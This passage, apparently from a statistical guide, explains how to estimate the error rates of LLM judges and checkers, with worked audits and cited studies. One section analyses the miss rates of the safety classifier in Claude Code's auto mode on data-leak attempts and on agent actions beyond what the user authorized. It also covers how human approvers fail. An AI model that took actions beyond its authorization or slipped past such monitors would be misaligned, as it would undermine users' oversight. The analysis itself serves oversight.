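In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods with the Rogan-Gladen correction and with an *efficient estimator*, which has the smallest variance that any such method can achieve in large samples. They proved that PPI++ with the best weight matches the efficient estimator for yes-or-no verdicts, and that simple prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. The next table uses their variance formulas to give the standard error of *p*, in percentage points, for 200 random labels and a very long log.

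| Method | Customer-answer judge (*s* = 80%, *f* = 2%, *p* = 10%) | Weak judge (*s* = 60%, *f* = 40%, *p* = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.7 | 17.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| Efficient estimator | 1.3 | 3.5 |

With the good judge, the efficient estimator makes 200 labels as informative as about 525 labels used without a judge. With the weak judge, the equivalent is about 208 labels, and the two simpler methods do worse than using no judge.

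Chen and colleagues also tested real judges on votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using a tenth of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen and 27 to 30 points wide with the efficient methods. A plain interval from the 41 to 49 labels alone would have been about 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges seem not to have reduced the number of labels needed on this task.

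All of these savings apply to *p*. A yes-or-no judge can't reduce the number of labels needed to estimate *e* from a random sample, because it gave every accepted output the same verdict. The efficient estimator shows why. For yes-or-no verdicts it reduces to

The rejection rate *r* and a sample with trusted labels give an estimate of *p*, the share of all outputs that are wrong:

*p* = *r* × (share wrong among rejected outputs in the sample) + (1 − *r*) × (share wrong among accepted outputs in the sample).

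The last factor is an audit estimate of *e*, so an operator who cares only about *e* should use every label on accepted outputs.

### Reusing a calibration set

Unlike the more efficient methods, Rogan-Gladen works even when the share of wrong outputs in the calibration set differs from the share in live use. Suppose half of the answers in a calibration set are wrong. The customer-answer judge would accept 20 of every 100 wrong answers and 98 of every 100 correct ones, so 17% of the accepted answers in the set would be wrong, compared with 2.2% in live use. Prediction-powered inference and the efficient estimator would be biased if they used this set, but Lee and colleagues show that Rogan-Gladen stays valid as long as *s* and *f* are the same in the set as in live use.

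But both rates can change with the generator. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tested sharing a calibration set between two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The judge, Mistral Large, barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The gap *s* − *f* was 9 points for Gemma's answers, with an interval that included zero, and 38 points for Qwen's. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in accuracy.

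| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True value | +4.8 | |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one shared calibration set | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one set per model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, one set per model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts favored the wrong model, and the shared correction more than doubled the error while giving a misleadingly narrow interval. Dividing by a small *s* − *f* magnifies any mismatch between the calibration set and the model. Using separate calibration sets removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to use. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but missed its true value.

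An operator makes the same comparison when replacing one generator with another and asking whether errors have fallen. The study recommends estimating *s* − *f* for each model and checking whether the two gaps differ, which requires labels for both models. The shared correction can still mislead when two models pass this check. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference between the gaps included zero, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were almost equal.

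When labels are very scarce and more can't be obtained, an operator can accept a little bias to get a steadier estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates *p*, *s* and *f* together but confines *s* and *f* to ranges that the labelled data make plausible. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all outputs alike. Estimating the rates separately for outputs where the judge was more confident and outputs where it was less confident lowered the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative.

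### Weighted samples for rare errors

A judge's confidence can also reduce the number of labels needed to audit accepted outputs, because confidence varies among outputs with the same verdict. Suppose 2% of accepted outputs are wrong, and the tenth with the lowest confidence contains 90% of those errors. A plain random sample of 300 estimates the error rate with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. If the operator instead draws 150 from the low-confidence tenth and 150 from the rest, and weights each group by its true size, the standard error falls to about 0.5. A plain sample would need roughly 900 labels to match that.

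Pinterest does something similar on a large scale. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a system that estimates each day the share of views on the site that went to content violating a given policy. Since users see only what enforcement hasn't removed, this is in effect an escaped error rate weighted by views. The system samples items with a probability that rises with their views and with a risk score from the company's safety models. It then divides each item's contribution by that probability, so a bad risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

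Using the risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. But relying on the scores too heavily makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, the interval narrowed by 46% when the sampling probability was proportional to the score. When the probability was proportional to the score's fourth power, the interval was nearly three times as wide as with proportional sampling, because a few violations with low scores then carry enormous weights.

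Every item also needs some chance of being audited, however safe it looks. A judge with a blind spot may be most confident in the outputs whose errors it can't detect, and an audit that skipped high-confidence outputs would never find those errors.

Even with good sampling, measuring rare errors takes many labels. Dobi and colleagues approximate the half-width of a 95% interval for an error rate *e* as 1.96√(*e*/*n*), where *n* is the effective sample size after allowing for unequal weights. Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value takes an effective sample of about 96,000. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for a typical policy, which is affordable only because a language model does most of the labelling.

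### Audits of filtered data and a permission classifier

Developers often use checkers to filter machine-written training data, and a few have published audits of what remained. For *Dual Optimal*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of good and deliberately flawed chatbot responses. A small language model and then four graduate students screened the examples, removing 8.8% in total. Another student audited a sample of the accepted examples for three types of error and found rates of 2.4%, 3.5% and 4.9%.

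An example can have more than one type of error, so the share of accepted examples with any error lies between 4.9% and the sum, 10.8%. Of every 1,000 examples, the screening removed 88 and accepted 912. If 10.8% of the accepted examples are wrong, that is about 98 errors. If every removal was justified (*f* = 0), the screening then caught 88 of 186 errors, a sensitivity of about 47%. If only 4.9% are wrong, the sensitivity rises to about 66%. Any unjustified removals would lower both sensitivities.

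Wang and colleagues describe the remaining error rates as low, partly because the screening had already removed 8.8% of the examples. With *s* at 47%, the screening cut the error rate from about 19% to 10.8%. But the removals don't show that few errors remained, because a screen that catches about half of all errors leaves about as many as it removes. Wang and colleagues also point out that no single criterion failed in more than 2.3% of examples in the student's audit, but dividing the errors among nine criteria would make each figure small even if the total were large.

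A language model also audited the examples and reported higher rates on all nine criteria. Its totals for the three types add up to 21.8%, which would put *s* at about 31%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model was oversensitive, but the student could equally have missed errors. The rates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but an expert could find out by reviewing the examples on which the student and the model disagreed.

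Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used coding agent, has an auto mode in which a classifier approves or blocks risky actions in place of the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real ones from the company's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized.

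The real cases are more relevant, and Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". It represents about nine misses out of 52, so the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they aren't a random sample of dangerous actions and exclude any that nobody noticed. If the classifier tends to overlook the same things as people do, its true miss rate is higher.

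A random audit of allowed actions would avoid this problem but could take a lot of work. If one in 1,000 of the actions the classifier reviews were dangerous and it missed 17% of those, about 0.017% of the allowed actions would be dangerous. Auditors would have to read about 18,000 allowed actions without finding a dangerous one to show that the rate was no higher than that. For errors this rare, a calibration set may be the only practical method, even if it is biased.

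Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a miss rate of 7% on attacks designed by the company Apollo Research, down from 12% before improvements to the classifier. It warns that this isn't the miss rate on real traffic. It also reports that about 10% of one customer's sessions included a blocked action and calls this "evidence it's doing real work". A block rate can't show that, because it includes any harmless actions that the classifier blocked.

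### Auditors who make mistakes

The methods so far treat the trusted labels as correct. If an auditor catches a share *a* of the errors and wrongly objects to a share *b* of the correct outputs, the audit will report an error rate of

*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*.

Missed errors lower the reported error rate, and false objections raise it. If 2.2% of accepted answers are wrong, an auditor who catches 70% of the errors and makes no false objections will report a rate of 1.5%. If the same auditor also objects to 1% of correct answers, the reported rate will be 2.5%.

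False objections have the larger effect when errors are very rare, as they did for the Korean backlights. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune Pinterest's labelling model mainly to avoid false objections, and have people check a random subset of the same daily sample to measure the model's error rates.

In code review, too, auditors can object to good work. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) audited AI-written code that had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of the software projects involved whether they would merge the changes. It also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, without revealing who wrote each change. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes.

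METR therefore divides the merge rates for AI-written code by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have turned down about half of the changes that passed the tests. The adjustment is equivalent to a Rogan-Gladen correction with *b* = 32% and *a* = 100%, which assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. If they caught only 80% of bad changes, a raw merge rate of 34% would mean about 71% of the changes were bad. The 68% baseline is also uncertain. With a sample of 47, it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's intervals don't include.

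The result depends on what counts as an error. Maintainers rejected many changes for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to detect. Unlike human developers, the AI systems (the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5) also had no chance to respond to comments. *e* is therefore high by the maintainers' standard and lower for an operator who needs only working code.

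Missed errors are the greater danger when auditors are tired or distracted. In an experiment commissioned by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's actions while doing coding work. When the software showed them a clearly dangerous command, 13.6% refused it, compared with 89% for the classifier. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

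These people were trying to finish a task, so a dedicated auditor would probably do much better, although errors would still be harder to catch because they are rare among accepted outputs. For an auditor who catches only a share *a* of errors, the rule of three becomes 3/(*na*). If *a* is 70%, finding no errors in a sample of 300 limits *e* to 1.4% instead of 1%. If *a* were 13.6%, the limit would be 7.4%.

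Like a second checker's sensitivity, *a* must apply to the errors that the first checker missed. An auditor who resembles that checker will miss many of them too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* acknowledges a risk of this kind. In its tests of code quality, human experts scored 15 of the 54 cases, and a model calibrated against those scores labelled the other 39. All the agents and judges came from one model family. If the labelling model tends to make the same mistakes as the judges, it will mark errors they missed as correct, which makes *s* look too high and *e* too low. More labels from the same source would narrow the interval without correcting this bias.

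## Planted errors and overlap between checkers

An operator with few trusted labels can estimate how many errors a checker misses either by planting known errors among the outputs and counting how many the checker catches, or by running several checkers on the same outputs and comparing what they find. Both methods reduce the need for labels by making assumptions about the errors that nobody has found.

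### Planting known errors

If an operator plants 60 known errors and the checker rejects 45, that suggests a sensitivity of 75%, with a 95% interval from about 63% to 84%. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed this method for computer programs in the early 1970s, and it became known as fault seeding. If testers catch three quarters of the planted faults, they have probably caught about three quarters of the natural ones too. If they have found 90 natural faults, the program probably had about 120, with about 30 left.

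The calculation works only if planted errors are as hard to catch as natural ones. If the testers catch only half of the natural faults, then finding 90 means there were 180, and 90 remain. Planted errors may well be easier to catch, because people usually make them by altering correct text, which tends to leave them contradicting the text around them, whereas a generator's own mistake can be consistent with everything that follows it.

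Three studies show how much catch rates depend on the type of error. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, had a language model insert errors into research papers from eight fields. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, put 145 errors into 55 manuscripts submitted to a machine-learning conference. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, put 4,123 errors into 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese. The table shows results for one checker from each study.

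| Study and checker | Type of planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | Flawed experiment or analysis | 85.2% |
| | False claim | 83.3% |
| | Faulty reasoning | 70.0% |
| | Altered equation or number | 47.3% |
| Alharbi, Pixtral Large (text only) | Invalid statistical claim | 67% |
| | Number that contradicts the results | 36% |
| | Reversed trend | 0% |
| He and colleagues, GPT-4o | General knowledge | 78.8% |
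| | Financial knowledge | 52.4% |
| | Financial reasoning | 57.4% |

Pixtral and GPT-4o are old models, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones. But their detection rates varied by error type, so the choice of which errors to plant can change the estimate. An operator who planted only invalid statistical claims would put Pixtral's sensitivity at 67%, although it caught just 18% of Alharbi's errors overall. The prompt matters too, since a one-sentence instruction to verify the manuscript's claims raised the combined detection rate for Pixtral and a second model from 12.1% to 22.2%.

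An operator who knows the natural mix of errors can reweight a checker's catch rates by error type. GPT-5.5 caught 71.6% of the errors that Nguyen and colleagues planted. If 70% of natural errors were altered equations or numbers and each other type made up 10%, the same rates for each type would give an overall rate of 57%. For the financial documents, He and colleagues compared their planted errors with 187 errors in 50 real documents. Reweighting to the real mix raises GPT-4o's overall rate only from 65% to 68%. However, reweighting can't correct for differences in difficulty within a type, and any count of natural errors includes only those that somebody noticed.

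Who writes the errors can also bias the result. GPT-4o wrote and screened the errors in the financial documents before experts checked them, and it then caught far more of them than any other model tested. He and colleagues attribute this to oversensitivity, and fewer than half of GPT-4o's reports were right, but the errors may also have been easier for it to detect because it wrote them. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk, since language models wrote and screened the errors they used and may have favored mistakes that other language models notice.

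Planted errors that aren't really errors bias the result the other way, because a checker that correctly ignores one is scored as having missed an error. When Nguyen and colleagues examined 40 of their planted errors by hand, they judged 33 to be real errors, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors.

These studies count errors that a reviewer comments on, and commenting on an error isn't the same as rejecting the output. GPT-5.5 made an average of 19 comments per paper on a separate set of real papers. A gate that rejected every paper with a comment would have a sensitivity near 100%, but it would also reject nearly all sound papers. To measure a gate, an operator should run it on sound outputs and on copies with planted errors. Running the originals also gives an estimate of *f*.

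### Planted targets and human inspectors

Airports in many countries routinely use planted errors. Their screening systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, notify the screener afterwards that the image was artificial, and record how many each screener catches. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked whether such plants also help people find real targets, which they tend to miss when targets are rare.

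In one experiment, 32 students searched displays for a T or an O, each of which appeared in a tenth of the displays. Adding displays with known targets, and giving feedback after them, raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6% without a clear change in false alarms. The benefit depended on which letters were planted. In another experiment, students who saw only one of the two letters in the planted displays got no better at finding the other.

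In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) compared planted targets with the double screening used for mammograms in the Australian state of Victoria, where two people read each image and a third settles disagreements. In their alternative, one person read each image and spent the time saved on images with planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. With simulated tumors, participants found more real targets, but only because they reported tumors more readily. They did not get better at recognizing tumors, and false alarms nearly tripled to about 20%.

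These results are compatible. Becker and colleagues compared people with and without plants, while Chen and Howe compared plants with a second reader. Chen and Howe also used harder images and had only seven pairs of initial readers in each experiment.

Planting errors can change the sensitivity it is supposed to measure. A human auditor's catch rate may rise during planting and fall once it stops. A language model that reads each output in a separate call doesn't have this problem.

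### Estimating errors from the overlap

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them, and counting how many animals in the next catch are marked. The same method, *capture-recapture*, can estimate the number of errors if a second checker takes the place of the second catch.

Suppose two checkers read the same 1,000 outputs and never reject a correct one. The first finds 60 errors, the second finds 50, and 40 errors are on both lists. The first checker therefore found 40 of the second's 50 errors, or 80%. If it found 80% of all errors, its 60 finds imply a total of 75. In general,

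*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂/*m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of errors each checker found and *m* is the number both found. The two lists contain 70 different errors, so 5 remain unfound. If the company sends out only the 930 outputs that both checkers accept, the escaped error rate is 0.5%.

Now suppose there are 45 more errors that neither checker can detect. The counts are still 60, 50 and 40, but the outputs contain 120 errors, and 50 of them remain unfound. The escaped error rate is 5.4%, ten times the estimate. The usual 95% interval for the total, about 69 to 81, falls well below 120 because it allows only for chance.

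The size of the mistake depends on how strongly the two checkers' catches go together. For a large number of errors, the estimate is close to

*N* × *s*₁*s*₂/(*s*₁*s*₂ + *c*),

where *N* is now the true total and *c* is the covariance between the two checkers' catches. It is positive if errors that one checker misses are more likely to escape the other, and the estimate is then too low. In the example with invisible errors, *s*₁ is 50%, *s*₂ is 41.7% and *c* is 0.125, which turns a true total of 120 into an estimate of 75. As with Eckhardt and Lee's programs, differences in difficulty are enough to make *c* positive.

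The planted errors in Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark give an idea of how strong this dependence can be. Six models used the same reviewing program, and each caught between 33.0% and 71.6% of the errors. If their misses had been independent, about 0.7% of the errors would have escaped all six, but 16.7% did. Much of that gap could come from planted errors that weren't really errors, which all six models would have been right to ignore. Either way, an operator who assumed independence would have underestimated how many planted errors escaped all six.

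The estimate can also be too high. Suppose a generator makes 50 arithmetic errors and 50 citation errors. One checker catches 80% of the arithmetic errors and 20% of the citation errors, and the other does the reverse. Each finds 50 errors, but they have only 16 in common, so the formula gives a total of 156 instead of 100. Applying the formula to each type separately gives the correct total of 50 for each.

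False finds also raise the estimate, because they lengthen one list without adding to the overlap. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, using two lists of where one part of the code in the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis uses another. The list from the compiled files was nearly complete. The other came from a simple text search, and 81.8% of the uses it reported between files were real. Because of the false uses, capture-recapture gave 1.22 (1/0.818) times the true number. Reviewers therefore need to confirm each reported error before an operator applies the formula.

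Some uses in the proof are not named in the source text, so any two text searches would both miss them. Two checkers can likewise miss the same errors.

Software engineers have used the method since 1992, when Eick and colleagues applied it to 13 reviews of requirements and designs. They didn't know how many defects those documents contained, so they couldn't check the estimates. According to Takamatsu and colleagues, Briand and colleagues later avoided this problem by putting 15 to 29 real defects back into each of four requirements documents. Such defects are more natural than invented ones, but they include only defects that somebody had already found.

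### Estimating everything from verdicts alone

*Latent class models* treat the true status of each output as unknown and estimate *p*, *s* and *f* from the pattern of verdicts, so unlike capture-recapture, they don't require anyone to confirm the errors.

With two checkers, each output has one of four results: both reject it, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. The four shares add up to 100%, so they give only three independent equations for five unknowns (*p* and two error rates for each checker). In the example above, the checkers both rejected 40 outputs, disagreed on 30 and both accepted 930. If nobody had confirmed the errors, *p* could be anywhere from 4.0% to 7.5%, even if the checkers' mistakes were independent and both did better than chance.

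Speybroeck, Praet and colleagues (2011), in *True versus Apparent Malaria Infection Prevalence*, give the count for larger numbers of tests.

| Checkers | Equations | Unknowns if mistakes are independent | Unknowns if mistakes can depend on each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 31 |

A third checker adds four equations and only two unknowns, so there are now as many equations as unknowns. But this assumes that one checker's verdict doesn't help predict another's among wrong outputs, or among correct ones. Without that assumption, adding checkers never provides enough equations.

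Another way to get as many equations as unknowns is to add a second population. Hui and Walter's method applies the same two tests to two groups with different prevalences, which gives six of each. It assumes that each test has the same error rates in both groups. An operator could try this with easy and hard tasks, or with outputs from two generators, but whatever makes *p* differ between the groups will probably change *s* too.

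Outside knowledge can replace the missing equations. Speybroeck and colleagues asked experts to give plausible ranges for the accuracy of three malaria tests. The data from Vietnam conflicted with the experts' view that microscopy catches at least 70% of infections, so the researchers lowered that limit to 40%. Such a conflict helps reveal a wrong guess, but the data won't expose every one.

### When the checkers aren't independent

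In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four tests, two of which tended to miss the same cases. They fitted a model that assumed independence to 504,000 sets of results and excluded the 6% for which the fit didn't converge. The model typically overestimated the sensitivities of the two related tests, by a median of 9.4 percentage points and sometimes by about 40. It also tended to underestimate prevalence. The 95% intervals for those two sensitivities contained the true values only about 18% of the time, and about 5% of the time in the largest samples.

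The model goes wrong because it infers accuracy from agreement. If two judges from one model family miss the same errors, it may rate both as accurate and count a third judge's rejections of those outputs as false alarms.

Standard checks of the model's fit often point to the wrong pair. One check flagged the two related tests in 12.1% of the simulations and the two unrelated tests in 64.9%. It was more reliable when the unrelated tests were much more accurate than the others, but an operator without labels wouldn't know whether they were.

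Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, recommend allowing for dependence between tests even when researchers aren't sure it exists, because doing so reduced precision only slightly in their simulations. They limited the number of unknowns by assuming that four of their five tests depended on each other in one simple way and that the fifth was independent. This is sensible if an operator has reason to expect that pattern, but language-model judges may not follow it.

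### Asking one judge repeatedly

Ten verdicts from one judge can provide much less evidence than verdicts from ten independent checkers. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025, revised 2026), Zhang and Martinez had seven open models judge 250 answers ten times each under three different prompts. On the 150 answers that were about half correct, ten verdicts were worth 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

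A latent class model that assumed independent verdicts underestimated the sum of the miss rate and the false rejection rate in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and set of answers, by a median of 31 percentage points. None of its 95% intervals for the miss rate contained the value calculated from human labels. The judges usually repeated their own verdicts, and the independence assumption made this consistency look like accuracy.

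Zhang and Martinez therefore added a correlation between verdicts on the same answer to their model. On the balanced set, about 90% of the new intervals for the miss rate contained the true value, but they averaged 53 percentage points wide. Without labels, the model also fails if the judge rejects correct answers at least as often as wrong ones.

When this correlation is unknown, four verdicts per output may not be enough, however many outputs the judge reads. Zhang and Martinez give two sets of rates that produce exactly the same distribution of verdicts. The last column shows the escaped error rate for a single verdict, calculated from the other rates.

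| Incoming error rate | Miss rate | False rejection rate | Correlation | Escaped error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 10% | 0.50 | 14% |
| 75% | 38% | 5% | 0.71 | 55% |

In theory, five verdicts are enough for almost any set of rates. But in simulations with a correlation of 0.9, where the two error rates truly summed to 25%, the estimate of that sum was still about 19 points too low with ten verdicts.

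If a judge gives the same verdict every time it reads an output, reading each output ten times gives the operator the same rejection rate as reading it once. Even when verdicts vary, the operator can't use them to tell an error that the judge always accepts from a correct output.

### Limits on the escaped error rate

Suppose the company uses only the first of the two checkers as its gate. That checker accepts 940 outputs, including the 10 confirmed errors that only the second checker found, so *e* is at least 1.1%. The capture-recapture estimate is 15 escaped errors, or 1.6% of accepted outputs. Chance variation aside, this is also a lower limit if reviewers have confirmed every find and the checkers tend to miss the same errors. If the checkers specialize in different errors, the true number may be lower.

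Planted errors can give an upper limit on *e*, but only if they are at least as hard to catch as natural ones. If the gate catches 45 of 60 planted errors, its sensitivity is probably at least 63%. With a rejection rate of 6%, that limits *e* to about 3.8%. But if the outputs also contain the 45 invisible errors, the gate catches only half of the natural errors and *e* is 6.4%. Easy plants make the estimate too low, so an operator who wants an upper limit should plant hard ones, such as real errors that an earlier checker missed.

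Latent class models and repeated verdicts give neither kind of limit. Their estimates of *e* will often be too low, because verdicts that miss the same errors agree with each other, and that agreement looks like accuracy. The estimates can also be too high, depending on which assumption fails.

A random audit of accepted outputs gives both a lower and an upper limit on *e*, and it can also show that the planted errors were too easy to catch. If *e* is really 6.4%, a sample of 300 accepted outputs will contain about 19 errors, but an operator relying on an upper limit of 3.8% would expect at most about 11.

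## A language-model review pipeline, worked from logs to decision

A company has a language-model judge review 10,000 answers to customers' questions, and the judge rejects 800. Experts then read a random 600 of the 9,200 accepted answers and find 18 errors. They also read a random 200 of the rejected answers and find that 140 are wrong.

### From two audits to the error rates

The first audit directly estimates the escaped error rate, *e*, at 18/600, or 3.0%, with an exact 95% interval of about 1.8% to 4.7%. We can fill in the cells missing from the log by scaling each audit's results up to its full group.

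| | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 560 | 240 | 800 |
| Accepted | 276 | 8,924 | 9,200 |
| Total | 836 | 9,164 | 10,000 |

The incoming error rate, *p*, is therefore 8.4%. The judge's sensitivity, *s*, is 560/836, or 67%, and its false rejection rate, *f*, is 240/9,164, or 2.6%.

These are estimates, and *s* is quite uncertain, mostly because *e* is. Across the interval for *e*, the number of escaped errors ranges from about 165 to 430, which takes *s* from 77% down to 56%. The audit of rejected answers adds little uncertainty. It puts the number of errors caught between about 505 and 610, which moves *s* only from 65% to 69%. To estimate *s* as precisely as possible, the company should have used about 720 of its 800 labels on accepted answers.

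If the company had instead taken a sensitivity of 90% from a benchmark and assumed no false rejections, it would have estimated *e* at only 1.0% from the same log.

### Whether 3% is tolerable

The answer depends on what the errors cost. Suppose 15 of the 18 errors are minor, such as a wrong opening time, and cost $2 each. The other three are serious, such as a wrong refund, and cost $100 each. Scaled up to all accepted answers, there would be 230 minor errors costing $460 and 46 serious ones costing $4,600, or about 55 cents per accepted answer. Many companies would accept that if a human reply costs several dollars more than a machine's. But the estimate is rough, because three serious errors in the sample could mean anywhere from about 10 to 130 among all accepted answers.

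The audit could also miss a much worse kind of error. Suppose five of the accepted answers tell customers that they can safely mix two cleaning products that produce a toxic gas, and each of these answers costs the company $10,000 on average. Together, the five would cost ten times as much as all the other escaped errors combined. The probability that a random sample of 600 contains none of them is (8,600/9,200)⁵, or 71%. After such a sample, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.5% of accepted answers, or 46, for this kind of error, so as far as the company knew, the cost could be anywhere from nothing to $460,000.

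In a larger random audit, experts would have to read about 4,150 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the five. If only 300 accepted answers mention household chemicals, they could read all of those instead. The company could also plant answers with errors of this kind and check whether the judge rejects them.

### Choosing a second judge

The value of a second judge depends on how many of the 276 escaped errors it catches. The table compares a judge that catches 67% of them with one that catches only 40% because it shares many of the first judge's misses. Both have the same false rejection rate as the first judge.

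| | Catches 67% | Catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Escaped errors caught | 185 | 110 |
| Correct answers rejected | 234 | 234 |
| Errors left | 91 | 166 |
| Escaped error rate | 1.0% | 1.9% |

The difference can determine whether the second judge is worth having. Given the costs above, the average escaped error costs about $18. If each rejected answer takes $7 of staff time, the better judge saves about $460 and the worse one loses about $390.

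The company can compare candidates without new labels by running them on the 18 errors its audit found. If a candidate catches 7 of the 18, its sensitivity to escaped errors is between about 17% and 64%, so the company can be fairly confident that this sensitivity is below 67%. Errors collected over several audits would make a better test.

### Ranking answers for human review

Human reviewers need different samples for measuring the escaped error rate, *e*, and for removing errors. A random sample is best for measuring *e* but contains few errors. If experts read another 460 accepted answers at random, 5% of the total, they will find about 14 of the 276 errors. They would remove more by starting with the answers most likely to be wrong.

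Gulati and Wunder compared the judge's own score with their probe of its internal activations. They had three open models answer problems from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and MATH (competition-style mathematics), then judge their own answers. The table shows the share of all errors found in the 5% of answers that each method ranked as most doubtful.

| Model and problems | Answers that were wrong | Errors found by the judge's score | Errors found by the probe |
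|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 26.3% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 30.8% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 12.0% | 22.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 20.0% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0% | 15.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 8.0% | 10.1% |

A random 5% of answers would contain about 5% of the errors, so even the judge's own score did better than random selection. The bottom row looks poor mainly because, when half of all answers are wrong, 5% of the answers can contain at most about 10% of the errors. The probe reached that limit, so nearly every answer it picked was wrong.

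When reviewers could read 20% of the answers, the probe was no longer clearly better than the judge's score for Gemma and Qwen on GSM8K. Training the probe also took thousands of labeled answers. A probe trained on one set of problems and used on the other ranked answers less well than one trained and used on the same set, and it did worse than the judge's score in five of six tests. The two sets of runs also differed in numerical precision and maximum answer length, so the change of problems may not be the only cause. Without labels from its own pipeline, a company should probably rank by the judge's score.

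At the rates in the table, that score would find between 22 and 85 of the company's 276 escaped errors in 460 answers. The real number could be lower because Gulati and Wunder ranked all of a model's answers, while the company would rank only those its judge had accepted. The judge would already have removed the errors it rated most suspicious.

Reviewers also can't always correct the errors they find. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested review queues on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. One queue ranked answers by risk alone. The other also used the severity of each type of error and how easily a reviewer could correct it. Nearly all the answers at the top of both queues were wrong, but the source material supplied a definite correction for about 102 of them in the second queue and only 43 in the first.

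Despite this gain, the second queue in one run left unreviewed all 60 answers that overstated the scope of their evidence, because such errors are hard to correct. The severity-weighted total of unreviewed errors also rose. Park and colleagues chose the weights themselves, so a company would need to set its own. But any ranking can permanently keep one kind of error at the bottom of the queue, where reviewers who read only the top would never see it.

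### Dividing the reviewers' time

The error rate in a ranked sample is a poor estimate of *e*. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranked machine translations from Pali by estimated risk. A panel of language models found major errors in 28% of the 500 riskiest passages, but in only 6.9% of a sample of 3,000 that itself contained too many risky passages. Reviewing the riskiest 40% would have caught 63% of the major errors and missed the rest, which were in lower-risk passages.

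The company should therefore first decide how precisely it needs to know *e*, set aside enough random audits for that, and spend the remaining time on ranked review. If it only needs to know whether *e* is below 5%, the 600 labels are enough. To measure a rate of 3% to within one percentage point, it would need about 1,100 labels. The random sample should come from the answers customers will receive after ranked review, because the corrections made during review change the error rate.

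### Guarantees for what the checker accepts

Some methods set the judge's threshold to keep the error rate below a chosen target. The operator runs the judge on a calibration set, calculates an upper confidence limit for the error rate at each threshold, and picks the loosest threshold whose limit meets the target. Suppose the company wants *e* to be at most 2%, with 95% confidence. If 600 labelled answers pass a threshold, no more than 6 of them can be wrong. At the present threshold, 18 are wrong, so the judge would have to accept fewer answers.

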